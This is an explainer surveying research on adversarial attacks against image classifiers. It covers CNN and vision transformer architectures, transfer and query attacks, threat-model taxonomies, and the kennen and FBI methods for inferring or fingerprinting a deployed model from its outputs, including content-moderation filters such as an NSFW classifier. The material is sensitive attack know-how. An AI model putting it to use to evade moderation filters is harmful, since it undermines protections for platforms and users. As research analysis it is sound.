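# Not knowing which image model is in use: convolutional networks, vision transformers and architecture secrecy

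## Convolutional networks, vision transformers and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more labels for it, such as "cat" or "explicit content". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numbers called weights. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, deliberate change to the pixels can make such a network return a wrong label, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Anyone who has the network's design and weights can easily compute such a change. Outsiders usually have neither, because operators of content filters and photo services do not have to publish the models they use.

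How much an attacker is hindered by not knowing the model depends on what exactly is unknown and how varied the models in use are. For most of the 2010s there was little variety, because almost every image classifier was a convolutional network (CNN). The variety increased after vision transformers (ViTs) appeared in 2020.

### Two ways to process an image

A CNN slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of learned weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where a pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge, occurs. Each layer has many filters and produces one map per filter, and the next layer applies its own filters to those maps. The maps get smaller deeper in the network, so a single value there summarises a large part of the picture. Hugging Face's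 *Model card for mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k* lists the map sizes for a small CNN with 2.55 million weights. The first stage produces 16 maps of 112 by 112 values, a later one 48 maps of 14 by 14, and the last 576 maps of 7 by 7. The final layers condense these into one score per category.

A ViT starts by cutting the picture into squares. A common version takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector) and adds a code for the patch's position. Then comes self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information. From each patch's vector the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and it replaces the vector of patch $i$ with a weighted mix drawn from all patches:

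$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of patch $i$ matches the key of patch $j$, wherever in the picture patch $j$ lies. A corner of the image can therefore influence the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas in a CNN that influence has to travel through many layers. The "base" size of ViT repeats the exchange in 12 layers and the "large" size in 24.

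The two families overlap in both design and training. Cutting a picture into patches and mapping each one to a vector is mathematically a convolution with a 16-by-16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. Some transformers replace this coarse step with several ordinary convolutional layers. In the hybrid ViT-R50, a ResNet-50, which is a widely used CNN with 50 layers, processes the picture first, and a transformer then takes its feature maps as input instead of raw patches. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tests this hybrid but describes its two parts in the reverse order. ViTs are commonly trained on a very large dataset and then on a smaller one, and Mahmood and colleagues point out that the CNNs known as Big Transfer models are trained the same way.

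### Which models are in use

There is no census of deployed image classifiers, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs the main public website for sharing trained models.

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) uses a collection that includes vision models from a public model hub for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and object detection. Transformers make up 42.0% of the collection, CNNs 21.8% and hybrids 5%. These shares count every model equally, regardless of how much it is used.

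Download counts take account of popularity. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 2,875 of the site's most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. CNNs' share of downloads fell from 11.3% in 2023 to 8.8% in 2025. These percentages cover every kind of model, including text generators, and the share of image-embedding models, the category closest to classifiers, fell much faster over the same period, from 14.8% to 6.6%. The fall in the CNN share may therefore reflect little more than the boom in other kinds of AI, rather than a shift from CNNs to ViTs.

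Download counts are unreliable, as the figures for two models show. In March 2026, Hugging Face showed 45.7 million monthly downloads for a ViT that flags explicit images. By June, the figure on its model card, Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, was 6.2 million ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"). The count for the small CNN described above changed little, from 20.8 million in March, according to Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 Fastest Models*, to 22.9 million in July. The ViT therefore went from about twice the CNN's downloads in March to just over a quarter of them by the summer. The actual use of image filters probably didn't change that much in a few months.

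Download counts do not measure how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and run it a billion times, while an automated test can download a model every hour without classifying anything. Longpre and colleagues describe a small language model that a popular software package downloads repeatedly for its own tests. For this reason they count at most one download per user per day, and they still call such figures "at best proxies for real usage".

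Figures for actual use are rarer. Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, had counted 154.8 million runs of Falconsai's classifier by September 2026. Microsoft's cloud catalogue also offers the model as a ready-made service, under the Hugging Face entry *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection*. At least one ViT is therefore heavily used in practice. However, none of this is a company's own account of the vision models in its production systems, which would be better evidence than any public counter.

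CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. According to Hugging Face's documentation, both encoders map into a shared space, where a dot product measures how well a picture and a phrase match. To classify an image, the user supplies phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and takes the best match. Hugging Face showed 28.8 million monthly downloads in April 2026 for OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14*, which uses a ViT as its image encoder. Many of those downloads may not be for classification, since the image generator Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from the same model. The name "CLIP" does not identify the architecture, because OpenAI also released versions with a ResNet as the image encoder.

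Both families are thus in heavy circulation, and an outsider cannot put a trustworthy ratio on the mix.

### The vocabulary of attack

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ a picture with true label $y$. An adversarial example is a picture $x+\delta$ with $f(x+\delta)\neq y$, where the change $\delta$ is within a perturbation limit, $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. The size of the change is most commonly measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Other norms measure the number of altered pixels ($\ell_0$) or the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$). An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its limit, and limits differ between studies. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Mahmood and colleagues allowed about 16 steps on ImageNet, the standard public collection of labelled photographs, and *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) allowed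 4.

The "target" is the classifier under attack, but a "targeted" attack is one that must produce a particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

An attacker who holds the weights $\theta$, a white-box attacker, can follow the slope of the classifier's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

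The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gets worse at predicting the true label. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, and the sign function keeps only "up" or "down". The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the limit. The difficulty for an outsider is that they don't know $\theta$.

A black-box attacker can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on a surrogate, a model the attacker fully controls, and hopes that the result also fools the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered pictures to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs. Some attacks combine the two, for instance by using a surrogate to find a good starting point for the queries.

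Mahmood and colleagues measure the transfer rate from classifier $C_i$ to classifier $C_j$ on $m$ pictures that both classify correctly:

$$t_{i,j}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k,y_k))\neq y_k\big]$$

Here $A_{C_i}$ is an attack computed on $C_i$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the attack's output fools $C_j$. The sum runs over all $m$ pictures, including any on which the attack failed against the surrogate $C_i$. The rate depends on which model is the surrogate, so $t_{i,j}$ and $t_{j,i}$ can differ widely.

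Not everyone counts this way. Many papers report the target's plain error rate under attack, which includes pictures that the target would have got wrong anyway. In a comparison of ImageNet attacks by Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, the target models erred on about 25% of unaltered pictures, so an attack that did nothing at all would have scored 25%. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey.)

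Query attacks depend heavily on how much the target returns: a single label, scores for the $k$ most likely labels (top-$k$ scores), or scores for every label. More detail should help the attacker, but researchers have paid little attention to top-$k$ scores, although commercial services often return them. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks and found only one originally designed for top-$k$ scores. They built a stronger one, but in some settings it still did worse than attacks that use only the label.

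### What "not knowing the model" can mean

The names of public checkpoints contain most of the relevant facts about a model, any of which an outsider may not know. In mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k, "mobilenetv3" is the series, "small_100" is the exact size, "lamb" is the training recipe (named after its optimisation method) and "in1k" is the training data, the 1,000-category version of ImageNet.

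| What is unknown | Possibilities the attacker has to reckon with |
|---|---|
| Architecture family | CNN, ViT, hybrid |
| Series and exact design | Among CNNs: MobileNet, ResNet or VGG, each in several sizes |
| Training recipe | Ordinary training, or training on adversarial examples |
| Training data | A public dataset, a private one, or one after the other |
| Checkpoint | Separate training runs of one design; fine-tuned or compressed copies |
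| Number of models | One classifier, an ensemble, or a chain of filters |

The rows are not successive levels of knowledge. The card for Falconsai's classifier lists the design and the public ViT it was fine-tuned from, but the 80,000 images used for fine-tuning are private. The same card also includes code for running a version built on YOLOv9, which is mainly convolutional, so an attacker who correctly identifies a website's filter as Falconsai's could still be wrong about the model family.

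An attack can lose much of its effect when the attacker doesn't know which model is in use, even if the surrogate and the target are both convolutional networks. The transfer attack LGV uses a ResNet-50 as its surrogate. In the figures that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected, its examples produced an error rate of 97.1% on ResNet-50 itself and 89.6% on the deeper ResNet-152. The rate was 82.2% on VGG-19 and 45.4% on Inception-v3, which belong to two other series of CNNs. Inception-v3's error rate with no attack was 23.8%.

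An attacker facing a defended classifier may gain more from learning how its owner trained it than from learning whether it is a CNN or a ViT. In experiments by Djilani and colleagues, adversarial training, in which the developer mixes adversarial examples into the training data, cut LGV's success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%. Among models with the same type of defence, architecture and size made little difference. Using surrogates that had also been adversarially trained raised the success rate against defended targets by 6.49 percentage points on average.

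In its guide *detect nsfw content*, Replicate advises customers to screen uploads with a light image filter and pass doubtful cases to a stronger model. When a picture has to pass several classifiers, the attacker must fool each one, and may know nothing about the second even after identifying the first.

### How threat models record ignorance

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. Suya and colleagues classify threat models for black-box attacks along four axes. The first, interactive access, is whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final picture. The second, feedback, is how much detail the target's output contains. The other two concern auxiliary data, the pictures the attacker has at the start. One is how much these pictures overlap with the target's training data (not at all, partially or completely), and the other is whether there are enough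 of them to train a useful surrogate.

The taxonomy by Suya and colleagues has no axis for architecture. If the attacker uses a ready-made surrogate, the taxonomy classifies the attack by the surrogate's training data. An attacker with an ImageNet-trained ResNet and another with an ImageNet-trained ViT therefore fall in the same cell, whatever the target is. This fits poorly with the survey's own explanation that the success of transfer attacks depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. The taxonomy does reveal another gap. Suya and colleagues found no transfer attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's, a situation they consider likely in practice.

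Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide an attacker's knowledge into four categories (model, data, training and defence) and rank the items within each. One item ranks above another if an attacker can derive the second from the first. The weights rank above the exact architecture, which ranks above a set of possible architectures, and scores for all labels rank above the top label alone. Some items have no order between them. For example, an attacker cannot derive the target's scores from its architecture, or its architecture from its scores.

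Their worked example shows that a "black-box" attacker can still know a lot about the target model. The researchers who introduced PGD tested several attackers, including a black-box one whose surrogate had "a different convolution architecture". In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's notation, this attacker knows a set of possible architectures, the training data, the original training procedure and the defence. The attacker lacked only the target's exact architecture, and the surrogate was already a convolutional network like the target.

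The notation has two limits in describing what an attacker knows about the architecture. The set of possible architectures must contain the true one, so the notation cannot represent an attacker who is certain that the target is a ResNet when it is a ViT. The survey's summary tables also use the same label, "possible architectures", whether the set contains two sizes of ResNet or every published design.

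The second limit affects the survey's comparison of attackers with and without the model's weights. Attackers who knew only which architectures the model might have, but had the training data and procedure, caused an error rate of 93.48% on ImageNet with the best transfer attack. Attackers who had the weights caused error rates between 95% and 100%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum infer that knowing the data and training procedure can largely make up for not knowing the model. But the targets in the transfer comparison were all undefended CNNs (ResNets, VGGs, DenseNets and an Inception network), and the perturbation limits differed from attack to attack. The inference is sound for an outsider who attacks an undefended CNN and knows how its owner trained it, but it may not hold for one who assumes the wrong model family.

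### Why a mixed population splits the threat model

Suppose a share $p_j$ of all targets belongs to family $j$, and surrogate $i$ transfers to that family at rate $t_{i,j}$. An attacker who does not know the family has to use the same surrogate for all targets and achieves a success rate of at most $\max_i\sum_j p_j t_{i,j}$. An attacker who knows it can pick the best surrogate for each family and achieves $\sum_j p_j\max_i t_{i,j}$. The difference is how much knowing the family raises the success rate of an attacker limited to one surrogate per target.

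In an invented example, a CNN surrogate fools 80% of CNNs and 30% of ViTs, while a ViT surrogate fools 80% of ViTs and 40% of CNNs. If nine targets in ten are CNNs, the uninformed attacker uses the CNN surrogate and succeeds 75% of the time, against 80% for the informed attacker. If the population is evenly split, the uninformed attacker does best with the ViT surrogate and succeeds 60% of the time, while the informed attacker still succeeds 80% of the time. Knowing the architecture therefore adds 5 percentage points in the first case and 20 in the second. When nearly all image models were CNNs, an attacker who guessed "CNN" was nearly always right, and researchers could treat "black-box attack" as one problem with one success rate. With a mixed population, the rate depends on the $p_j$, which outsiders don't know, as the download figures show.

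Experiments are needed to measure how far transfer rates actually fall between families, and the older research offers little guidance. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer, and the original evidence for each came from CNNs or simpler feed-forward networks, not transformers.

Query attackers use the target's own responses to guide the attack instead of relying on a surrogate. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison, one attack that used only the returned labels reached an error rate of 99.49% on undefended ImageNet models. The model family matters to such an attacker mainly because it affects how many queries the attack needs, and a service that limits or monitors queries can push the attacker back towards surrogates. An attacker can also use a few queries to identify the target model and then choose a surrogate accordingly.

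## Predicting the architecture from a classifier's answers: the kennen experiments

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, was the first systematic attempt to work out a network's design from its answers. Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained thousands of classifiers whose designs they knew, sent them all the same pictures, and trained another network, which they call a metamodel, to predict each classifier's design from its answers. Their three methods share the name "kennen", which means "to know" in German and "to dig out" in Korean.

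Most of the work concerns digit classifiers small enough to train by the thousand. A second experiment, on 19 full-size photograph classifiers, also measures how much an attacker gains from predicting the architecture.

### Eleven thousand digit classifiers

The digit classifiers are trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They all have two to four convolutional layers, followed by two to four fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A final layer gives one score for each of the ten digits.

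Within this skeleton, Oh and colleagues varied twelve attributes. Eight describe the architecture, such as the number of layers, the filter size, and whether the classifier is a single network or an ensemble. The eight also include max-pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Two more describe the training procedure (the optimisation algorithm and the number of images per training step). The last two are which part of the MNIST training images the network learned from and how large that part was.

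The options combine in 18,144 ways. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 networks, which took 40 days of GPU time, and discarded those with an accuracy below 98%, leaving 8,582. They then added ensembles of networks that differed only in their random starting point, which brought the collection to 11,282 models. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and tested how well it predicted the attributes of 1,000 others.

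### Three ways to question a classifier

The simplest method, kennen-o, sends every classifier the same fixed set of ordinary digit images. With 100 images and ten scores for each, the metamodel receives a list of 1,000 numbers, from which it predicts all twelve attributes at once. Its training objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb E_{f\sim\mathcal F}\Big[\sum_{a=1}^{12} L\big(m^a_\phi\big([f(x^i)]_{i=1}^{n}\big),\,y^a\big)\Big]$$

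$f$ is a classifier from the training collection $\mathcal F$, $x^i$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ query images, and $f(x^i)$ is the classifier's answer to it. The metamodel, with weights $\phi$, turns the $n$ answers into a prediction $m^a_\phi$ for each attribute $a$. The attribute's true value is $y^a$, and $L$ is again the loss. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimize the total loss over the twelve attributes, averaged over the training classifiers.

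The second method, kennen-i, has no metamodel. It crafts a single image that makes the digit classifier itself reveal one attribute:

$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb E_{f\sim\mathcal F}\big[L(f(x),y^a)\big]$$

The optimisation changes the pixels of $x$ until networks with max-pooling label the image "1" and networks without it label the image "0". The attacker then sends the image to the target and reads the attribute off the returned digit. This correctly identified whether the target used max-pooling in 94.8% of cases. The attacker needs gradients from the training classifiers but not from the target. However, each image reveals only one attribute, which can have at most ten possible values because there are only ten digits. The images also look unnatural, so an operator who monitors queries might notice them.

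The third method, kennen-io, crafts the query images and trains a metamodel to interpret the answers. It uses the same objective as kennen-o but also minimises it over the images $x^1,\dots,x^n$. Oh and colleagues first trained the metamodel on ordinary digits, then alternated between improving the images and improving the metamodel.

### How much the answers reveal

With 100 queries and full scores, kennen-o averaged 73.4% accuracy across the twelve attributes, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Crafted images raised the average to 80.1%. The table shows how kennen-o's accuracy on some of the attributes varied with how much of the classifier's answer the metamodel received.

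| Attribute | Guessing | Scores for all digits | Ranking of all digits | Top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 50.0% | 94.9% | 90.8% | 58.8% |
| Dropout | 50.0% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 56.9% |
| Activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 63.0% | 38.9% |
| Optimisation algorithm | 33.3% | 71.8% | 65.3% | 36.1% |
| Part of the training data used | 14.3% | 90.0% | 86.6% | 30.7% |
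| Single network or ensemble | 50.0% | 54.0% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 39.5% |

The answers contain information about how the classifier was trained as well as about its architecture. It was much harder to tell whether the target was an ensemble, and even kennen-io reached only 60.2% on that attribute. However, the ensembles consisted of networks with identical attributes, so this result does not show how hard it would be to detect an ensemble of different designs.

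The metamodel's mistakes suggest that it detected real differences in design. It confused two-layer networks with three-layer networks more often than with four-layer ones, as expected if depth changes the scores gradually. Differences in the networks' accuracy explain little of the result, because median accuracy was nearly the same for almost every attribute value. Training-set size was an exception, with a median of 99.0% for networks trained on all the images and 98.5% for those trained on a quarter of them.

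When the classifiers returned only a ranking of the ten digits, without scores, the metamodel's accuracy fell by less than four points on average. When they returned only the top label, it fell by nearly 34 points to 39.5%, not far above guessing. The classifiers were all good at their task, typically mislabelling only one or two of 100 ordinary digits, so nearly all of them returned nearly the same 100 labels, whatever their design. Training pushes every network towards the same top label but does little to constrain the order of the wrong ones. A network that correctly classifies a "7" may rank "1" or "9" second, depending partly on how its developers built and trained it.

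A test with only the least likely label supports this explanation. It also used a single label per query, yet it gave an average accuracy of 54.4%. Few services would return only the least likely label, but many return a short ranking. In such a ranking, adding the second most likely label raised accuracy the most, and each further label added less.

Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single-label answers already reveal a great deal, which is true when the classifier returns the least likely label. When it returns the top label, as services normally do, an attacker sending ordinary digits beat guessing by 4.6 points. Crafted images do better even with the top label. With one image per attribute, kennen-i reached an average accuracy of 52.7%, because its images are designed to make the classifiers disagree. Returning only the top label, without scores, therefore protects a digit classifier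 well against natural-looking queries but less well against crafted ones.

Accuracy rose with the number of queries up to about 500, then levelled off. It also increased with the number of training classifiers and was still rising at 5,000, the most that Oh and colleagues used.

### Targets unlike the training networks

The main test was relatively easy for the metamodel. Ten thousand draws from 18,144 combinations produce many repeats, so a test network could have the same twelve attributes as a network in the training set, with only a different random start. Oh and colleagues made the task harder by withholding some attribute values from training. They then measured how much of the metamodel's advantage over guessing remained, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is the accuracy in the main test.

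A kennen-io metamodel trained on networks with two or three convolutional layers kept 92.0% of its advantage on networks with four. It kept 80.7% when the test networks also had more fully connected layers than any in training. In the hardest case, where the optimisation algorithm and the number of images per training step were both new, it kept 70.0%. Kennen-o, which uses fixed queries, did somewhat worse in every case and kept 64.2% in the hardest.

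These scores exclude the withheld attributes. A metamodel trained without any four-layer networks can still detect dropout in one, but it cannot identify the network as having four layers. All the test networks also shared the training networks' basic structure, and all were trained on MNIST. Changing the training data reduces accuracy much more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DREAM* that kennen's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40%, close to chance, when the target had been trained on a different type of image.

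### Nineteen photograph classifiers

Training thousands of ImageNet classifiers would have taken too much computation, so for the second experiment Oh and colleagues used 19 ready-made ones from the software library PyTorch. They belong to five series: SqueezeNet (two networks), VGG (four), VGG with batch normalisation (four), ResNet (five) and DenseNet (four). Batch normalisation is an extra step that rescales values inside the network, so the second and third series are closely related. The metamodel had to predict only the series.

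In each round, Oh and colleagues held out one network from every series as a target and trained kennen-o on the other 14. Kennen-o identified the right series 90.4% of the time with 100 photographs as queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The two SqueezeNets are easy to identify by accuracy alone, since they mislabel about 42% of ImageNet pictures and none of the other networks mislabels more than 31%. The error rates of the other four series overlap, so kennen-o must have used something else to separate them.

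The averages cover 100 rounds, but they all draw on the same 19 networks. For SqueezeNet, the metamodel had a single training example in each round, either version 1.0 or version 1.1, and was tested on whether it could recognise the other version as a SqueezeNet.

Oh and colleagues compared levels of output detail on digits but not on photographs. The top label should reveal more with photographs, because ImageNet networks make many more mistakes and choose among a thousand labels.

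### What the prediction was worth to an attacker

Knowing the series is useful if adversarial examples transfer better within a series than between series. To test this, Oh and colleagues used a method from their earlier work to compute attacks on several surrogates at once, then measured how often each target mislabelled the altered pictures. For attacks within a series, the surrogates were all of its members except the target. The rates in the table are percentages and include pictures that the target would have mislabelled without the attack.

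| Surrogates | SqueezeNet | VGG | VGG with batch norm. | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNet | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGG | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGG with batch norm. | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
| ResNet | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNet | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| One network from each series | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

The bottom row shows the result for an attacker who does not know the series and uses a mixed ensemble of surrogates, an approach that *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) introduced. This attacker caused an average misclassification rate of 82.2%. The rate was 85.7% when the attacker first predicted the series with the metamodel and then used surrogates from that series. It was 86.2% when the attacker knew the true series, and 100% when the attacker had the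 target's own weights.

The prediction therefore gained the attacker 3.5 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap between the uninformed and white-box attackers. Oh and colleagues suggest that their results blur the distinction between white-box and black-box models. That may be fair for a network's attributes, but for attacks a gap of 14 points remained even when the attacker knew the series.

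The gain is small mainly because even the uninformed attacker knew that the target belonged to one of five series, so the mixed ensemble always contained a network from the target's series. Against the two VGG series, the ensemble contained two networks closely related to the target and did almost as well as the specialised surrogates.

An attacker who could not use a mixed ensemble would have gained much more from knowing the target's series. The twenty combinations in the table whose surrogates and target come from different series average 61%. Picking one series at random would therefore give about 66%, some 20 points less than knowing the right one. Using a mixed ensemble of all the candidate series removes most of that gap.

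The gain also varied widely between targets. Knowing the series added 12 points against ResNets and 10 against DenseNets, but only two or three against the VGG series. It lost six points against SqueezeNets, a series with only two members, which left the informed attacker with one surrogate compared with five in the mixed ensemble. Knowing the series helps little unless the attacker can find several other networks from it.

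These differences are clearer than the overall gain of 3.5 points. The transfer rates come from only 100 photographs, so a single rate near 80% has a standard error of about four points. Averaging over the targets reduces this error, but probably not by much, because the targets tend to fail on the same photographs.

Relying on the prediction is also risky, because the attacker gives up the mixed ensemble. If wrong predictions fell evenly on the other series, the metamodel would have to be right about 84% of the time to match the mixed ensemble. Kennen-o was more accurate than that. Its mistakes also seem to have done little harm, since the attack did only half a point worse with the predicted series than with the true one. Kennen-o may mostly have confused close relatives such as the two VGG series, whose adversarial examples transfer well to each other.

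Later work makes the mixed ensemble look even stronger. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 surrogates, including both CNNs and ViTs, against targets with other architectures. Each doubling of the number of surrogates raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Averaging the surrogates' gradients failed for large ensembles because the gradients pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled out, so they had to use a method that favours directions the surrogates share. Their attacks were targeted, which is harder than causing any mistake, and they did not include an attacker who knew the target's series. Even so, their results suggest that adding surrogates can make up for at least part of what an attacker does not know about the architecture.

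### Only convolutional networks

All the classifiers in both experiments were convolutional, as was normal in 2017. The experiments therefore show that answers can reveal the series of a CNN, but they did not test whether answers can also distinguish a CNN from a ViT. That could be easier, since CNNs and ViTs differ more than VGG and ResNet do.

A metamodel trained on five convolutional series can only output one of those series, whatever the target is. If the target were a ViT, the output would be wrong, and the attacker would then replace the mixed ensemble with surrogates from a single, unrelated series. The photograph experiment did not test this failure, because every target came from a series used to train the metamodel. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the method foundational but list the same weakness, along with the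 computing time needed to build the training collection.

Building the collection is easier than it was, because public sites now offer far more than 19 trained image classifiers, including both convolutional networks and vision transformers. An attacker can assemble a larger and more varied set without training any, but the weakness remains for unpublished designs.

Kalin, Ciolino and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box to White Box*, also used ready-made networks, taking seven from the Keras software library. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the networks apart by their scores for the thousand ImageNet labels. On nine of ten image collections it reached an average precision of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and on the tenth, which supplied only five images, 0.84. All seven networks were again convolutional. The random forest also had an easier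 task than kennen-o, because it had to identify the same seven checkpoints it had learned from. This makes it a form of fingerprinting, one that can use ordinary photographs instead of crafted images.

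## Identifying a known model from its answers to ordinary photographs

An attacker who recognises the exact checkpoint behind a service gains much more than one who can only predict its series. If the checkpoint is public, the attacker can download it and use the target's weights to compute attacks. In the photograph experiment by Oh and colleagues, only an attacker with those weights could make the target mislabel every picture.

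Most fingerprinting methods are meant for owners who suspect that someone has stolen their model, and they use specially altered images as queries. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) showed that unaltered photographs are enough. It also extended the task from detection, where an owner checks a single suspicion, to identification, where an attacker finds out which of many models is in use.

### The 35 models and their variants

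Maho and colleagues collected 35 ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries. Going by the names in their appendix, 26 are CNNs and the other nine use self-attention: ViT-B/16, Swin, PiT, Twins, ConViT, CoaT and three sizes of LeViT. Some of these nine are hybrids, such as LeViT, which starts with convolutional layers. The kennen experiments, by contrast, used only CNNs. Maho and colleagues do not break down their results by architecture family, so it is unclear from them whether CNNs or ViTs are easier to recognise.

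The collection includes four versions of EfficientNet-B0 and three of ResNet-50. Versions of the same network share a design but come from separate training runs, and Maho and colleagues treated each one as a different model.

A provider who uses a public model may modify it to save computation, resist attacks or hide where it came from. To imitate this, Maho and colleagues made 1,046 variants of the 35 models. Some variants have changed weights, for example after fine-tuning or pruning (removing the less important weights). Others keep the original weights but process each picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG. Maho and colleagues discarded any variant whose accuracy was more than 15% below the original's. A model and its variants form a lineage, with about 30 members on average.

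### When the target is on the attacker's list

In the simpler case, the target is identical to one of the models or variants the attacker holds. The attacker runs every candidate on a pool of 20,000 photographs and stores the answers. They then send the target one of these photographs and rule out every candidate whose stored answer differs from the target's.

The next photograph should be the one that will strike out the most. For each photograph $x$ in the pool, the attacker computes the number of lineages that would remain on average:

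$$s(x)=\sum_{y} n(x,y)\,\frac{|M(x,y)|}{|A|}$$

$A$ is the set of remaining candidates, $M(x,y)$ is the subset that gives answer $y$ to photograph $x$, and $n(x,y)$ is the number of lineages in that subset. The fraction is the probability of answer $y$ if all remaining candidates are equally likely. The attacker sends the photograph with the lowest $s(x)$.

In an invented example, the attacker has four candidates, each from its own lineage, and three photographs:

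| Candidate | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | fox | wolf |
| B | cat | fox | dog |
| C | cat | cat | dog |
| D | lynx | dingo | dog |

Photograph 1 would leave three candidates with probability 3/4 and one with probability 1/4, an average of 2.5. Photograph 3 also averages 2.5, and photograph 2 averages 1.5, so the attacker sends photograph 2 first. If the target answers "cat" or "dingo", that one query identifies it. If it answers "fox", A and B remain, and the attacker sends photograph 3 to tell them apart. Photograph 1 would not help, because both models label it "cat".

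With the full collection, this procedure identified the target's lineage in at most five queries. When the target returned its top five labels, one query identified 90% of lineages. The attacker never confused two lineages, even when they shared a design. It failed only to distinguish a few pairs of variants of the same model, which gave the same answers to the whole pool. Testing one guess about the target took at most three queries.

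The attacker needs few extra queries when the list of candidates is longer. When the target returned only its top label, each additional 500 candidates added about one query, at least up to the roughly 1,100 that Maho and colleagues tested. Most of the work is running every candidate on the pool, which the attacker can do in advance without contacting the target.

One top label is rarely enough to identify a lineage. A single photograph could separate all 35 original models only if each gave it a different label. At least 34 of those labels would be wrong, which is unlikely because these models are right more than 70% of the time. A ranked list of five labels is much more distinctive. A thousand categories allow almost $10^{15}$ such lists, and training does little to fix the order of the labels below the first, as the kennen experiments also suggested.

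Elimination only works if the target's answers match the stored ones exactly. If the provider modified the model in a way the attacker did not anticipate, a single changed answer eliminates the correct candidate.

### When the target may be an unknown variant

For this harder case, Maho and colleagues replaced elimination with a statistical comparison. Two models from the same lineage should tend to succeed and fail on the same photographs, even if some of their answers differ.

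The attacker needs a reference label for each photograph. This is the true label if the attacker knows it, and otherwise the label that most of the attacker's models choose. If the target returns one label, the attacker records a 1 when it matches the reference and a 0 when it doesn't. If the target returns $k$ labels, the attacker records the position of the reference label in the list, or 0 if it is missing. Let $Z$ be the target's record on a photograph and $Y$ the record of a known model. Their mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other:

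$$I(Z,Y)=\sum_{z,y}P(z,y)\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

$P(z,y)$ is the share of the queried photographs on which the target's record is $z$ and the known model's is $y$, while $P(z)$ and $P(y)$ are the shares for each model separately. Maho and colleagues turn this into a distance:

$$D=1-\frac{I(Z,Y)}{\min\big(H(Z),H(Y)\big)}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied a model's record is. The distance is 0 if the two records are identical and 1 if they are statistically independent.

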